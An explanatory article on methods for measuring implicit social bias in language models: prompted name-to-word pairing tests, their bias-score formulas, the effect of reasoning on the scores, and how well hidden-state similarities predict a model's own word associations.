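Few people use BERT to fill gaps today, and many developers of chat models don't publish the models' hidden states or complete probabilities. In 2025, Bai and colleagues introduced a test that needs only the model's answers. The prompt contains two names, such as *Ben* and *Julia*, and a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family. The model must write one of the names next to each word.

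Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, give the score as:

bias score = share of career words paired with *Ben* + share of family words paired with *Julia* − 1

The score is 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype, −1 if every pairing reverses it and 0 if the names are spread evenly. If three of seven career words go to *Ben* and five of seven family words go to *Julia*, the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14.

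Bai and colleagues tested models that showed little bias when asked directly, using 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found a significant bias in the expected direction for 15. Apsel and Jones repeated those 15 tests to see whether letting a model reason before it answers changes the results. Each figure is an average over the 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs of each.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
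| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's score fell by more than two thirds when the researchers switched on a setting in the same model. The GPT comparison is less direct because it uses two different models, and for Llama the researchers only added a request to think step by step. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers may not apply to current ones.

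Apsel and Jones also tested words that people rate as neutral but that tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as *restore* and *cause*. Models paired them with positive and negative words as expected, and reasoning made no significant difference. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken word associations in general. Instead, some models probably recognise a social stereotype while reasoning and avoid it, perhaps because of their safety training. Unlike a WEAT on hidden states, this test therefore measures the combined effect of a model's associations and anything it does to suppress them.

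In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) used the method with the words *transgender* and *cisgender*. They gave seven models lists of five positive and five negative words, in English and Spanish. Most scores were positive, meaning the models paired negative words with *transgender* more often. The bias was most consistent for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

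Their formula looks similar but divides by different totals:

bias score = (negative words given to *transgender* / all words given to *transgender*) + (positive words given to *cisgender* / all words given to *cisgender*) − 1

Suppose a model assigns one negative word to *transgender* and the other nine words to *cisgender*. Hirsch and colleagues' formula gives a score of 1/1 + 5/9 − 1 = 0.56, while Apsel and Jones's gives 1/5 + 5/5 − 1 = 0.20. Scores from the two studies are comparable only if the models use both labels about equally often. If a model never uses one of the labels, Hirsch and colleagues' score is undefined.

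Hirsch and colleagues also asked the models to give a medical appointment to one of two patients, one transgender and one cisgender. Several models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health clinics, and most favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology. When asked directly, every model answered that both patients should be treated equally. The association score can suggest that a model treats the groups differently, but it doesn't predict which group a particular decision will favour.

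### Is a word list in an instruction a natural input?

Asking a chat model to label a list of words avoids some of the problems with isolated-word tests. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and labelling the items on a list is an ordinary task. The words aren't in first position, and the tester doesn't have to choose a layer, a token or a correction. The model also produces the answer itself, unlike an averaged vector.

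The task itself is strange, though, because nobody normally needs to know whether *office* goes with *Ben* or *Julia*, and there is no correct answer. A list of career and family words, with one male and one female name, encourages the model to sort by the stereotype because no other rule is available. A person who sorted the list that way might only have guessed what the test was about. The prompt also doesn't allow the answer "neither", so the test can't distinguish a weak association from a strong one that leads to the same choice.

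The words on the list also influence one another. Once a model has paired *salary* with *Ben*, that answer may lead it to pair similar words with *Ben* too, which would push the score towards 1 even if the two names were almost equally likely for the first word. Asking about one word at a time would prevent this. Hirsch and colleagues rotated three versions of the instructions to reduce the effect of wording, and they acknowledge that their test ignores the wider context in which people use words. Neither they nor Apsel and Jones compared their results with results for the same words in running text.

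The prompted test avoids the original problem of giving BERT a word without enough context. But it has a similar problem, because the word list it gives a chat model may itself suggest the stereotyped answer.

### Do hidden states predict a model's associations?

A tester with access to a model's hidden states could use both approaches and compare them. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 5,000 common English nouns, though not to measure bias. It used eight instruction-following decoder models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5.

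The researchers measured each model's associations in two ways. In the forced-choice task, the model received a word and 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials per word, each of the other nouns appeared once as an option. In the free-association task, the model gave five associated words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per word. They counted two nouns as similar if the model gave similar responses to both.

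The researchers then extracted each noun's hidden states with four kinds of surrounding text, subtracted the mean vector and computed the cosines. They correlated these cosines with the similarities from the model's answers, over 500,000 pairs of nouns. The table gives the averages over all layers and models.

| Text around the word | Forced choice | Free association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 real sentences, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 |
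| "What is the meaning of the word *word*?" | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Instructions for the forced-choice task | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instructions for the free-association task | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Averaging over real sentences did worst, although Tikhomirova and Wulff had found that it predicted word properties slightly better than a template did. The two results are compatible, since an average over many sentences may better reflect what a word means to people, while a vector from a short question about the word is closer to what the model uses when asked about it. Matching the instructions to the task can't explain the advantage of the short-question vectors, because the free-association instructions did just as well on the forced-choice data.

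The best layer also depended on the text. The match with forced choice was closest about 30% of the way through the network with the question or the instructions, but about 72% of the way through with averaged sentences. A tester who takes the layer from one study and the input from another could easily choose a layer that doesn't suit the input.

This suggests that bias tests meant to predict a chat model's answers should use a short question or instruction. But even a correlation of 0.46 leaves nearly 80% of the variation in the model's choices unexplained, and the match with free association is much weaker. So a WEAT score of zero from hidden states is poor evidence that a model will give unbiased answers, and a high score doesn't guarantee biased ones.

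The correlations may also overstate or understate how well the vectors would measure bias. They cover all kinds of noun pairs, such as *dog* and *leash* or *dog* and *ceiling*, while a WEAT depends on whether *nurse* is slightly closer to one group's words than to another's. The correlation was weaker for less common nouns (0.37 for the rarest third, 0.47 for the most common), so the vectors may work less well in tests that use rare names.

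The lowest correlation for any model was 0.08, for Qwen2.5 with averaged sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues don't explain it, but the hidden states of nouns that open a sentence could be responsible, because Qwen2.5 doesn't put a start token before the text. Leaving out those sentences would be an easy check.

Schiekiera and colleagues didn't test isolated words or measure social bias. A direct test would run WEAT on a model's vectors from bare words, templates, instructions and real sentences, then compare each set of scores with the pairings the same model makes when prompted.
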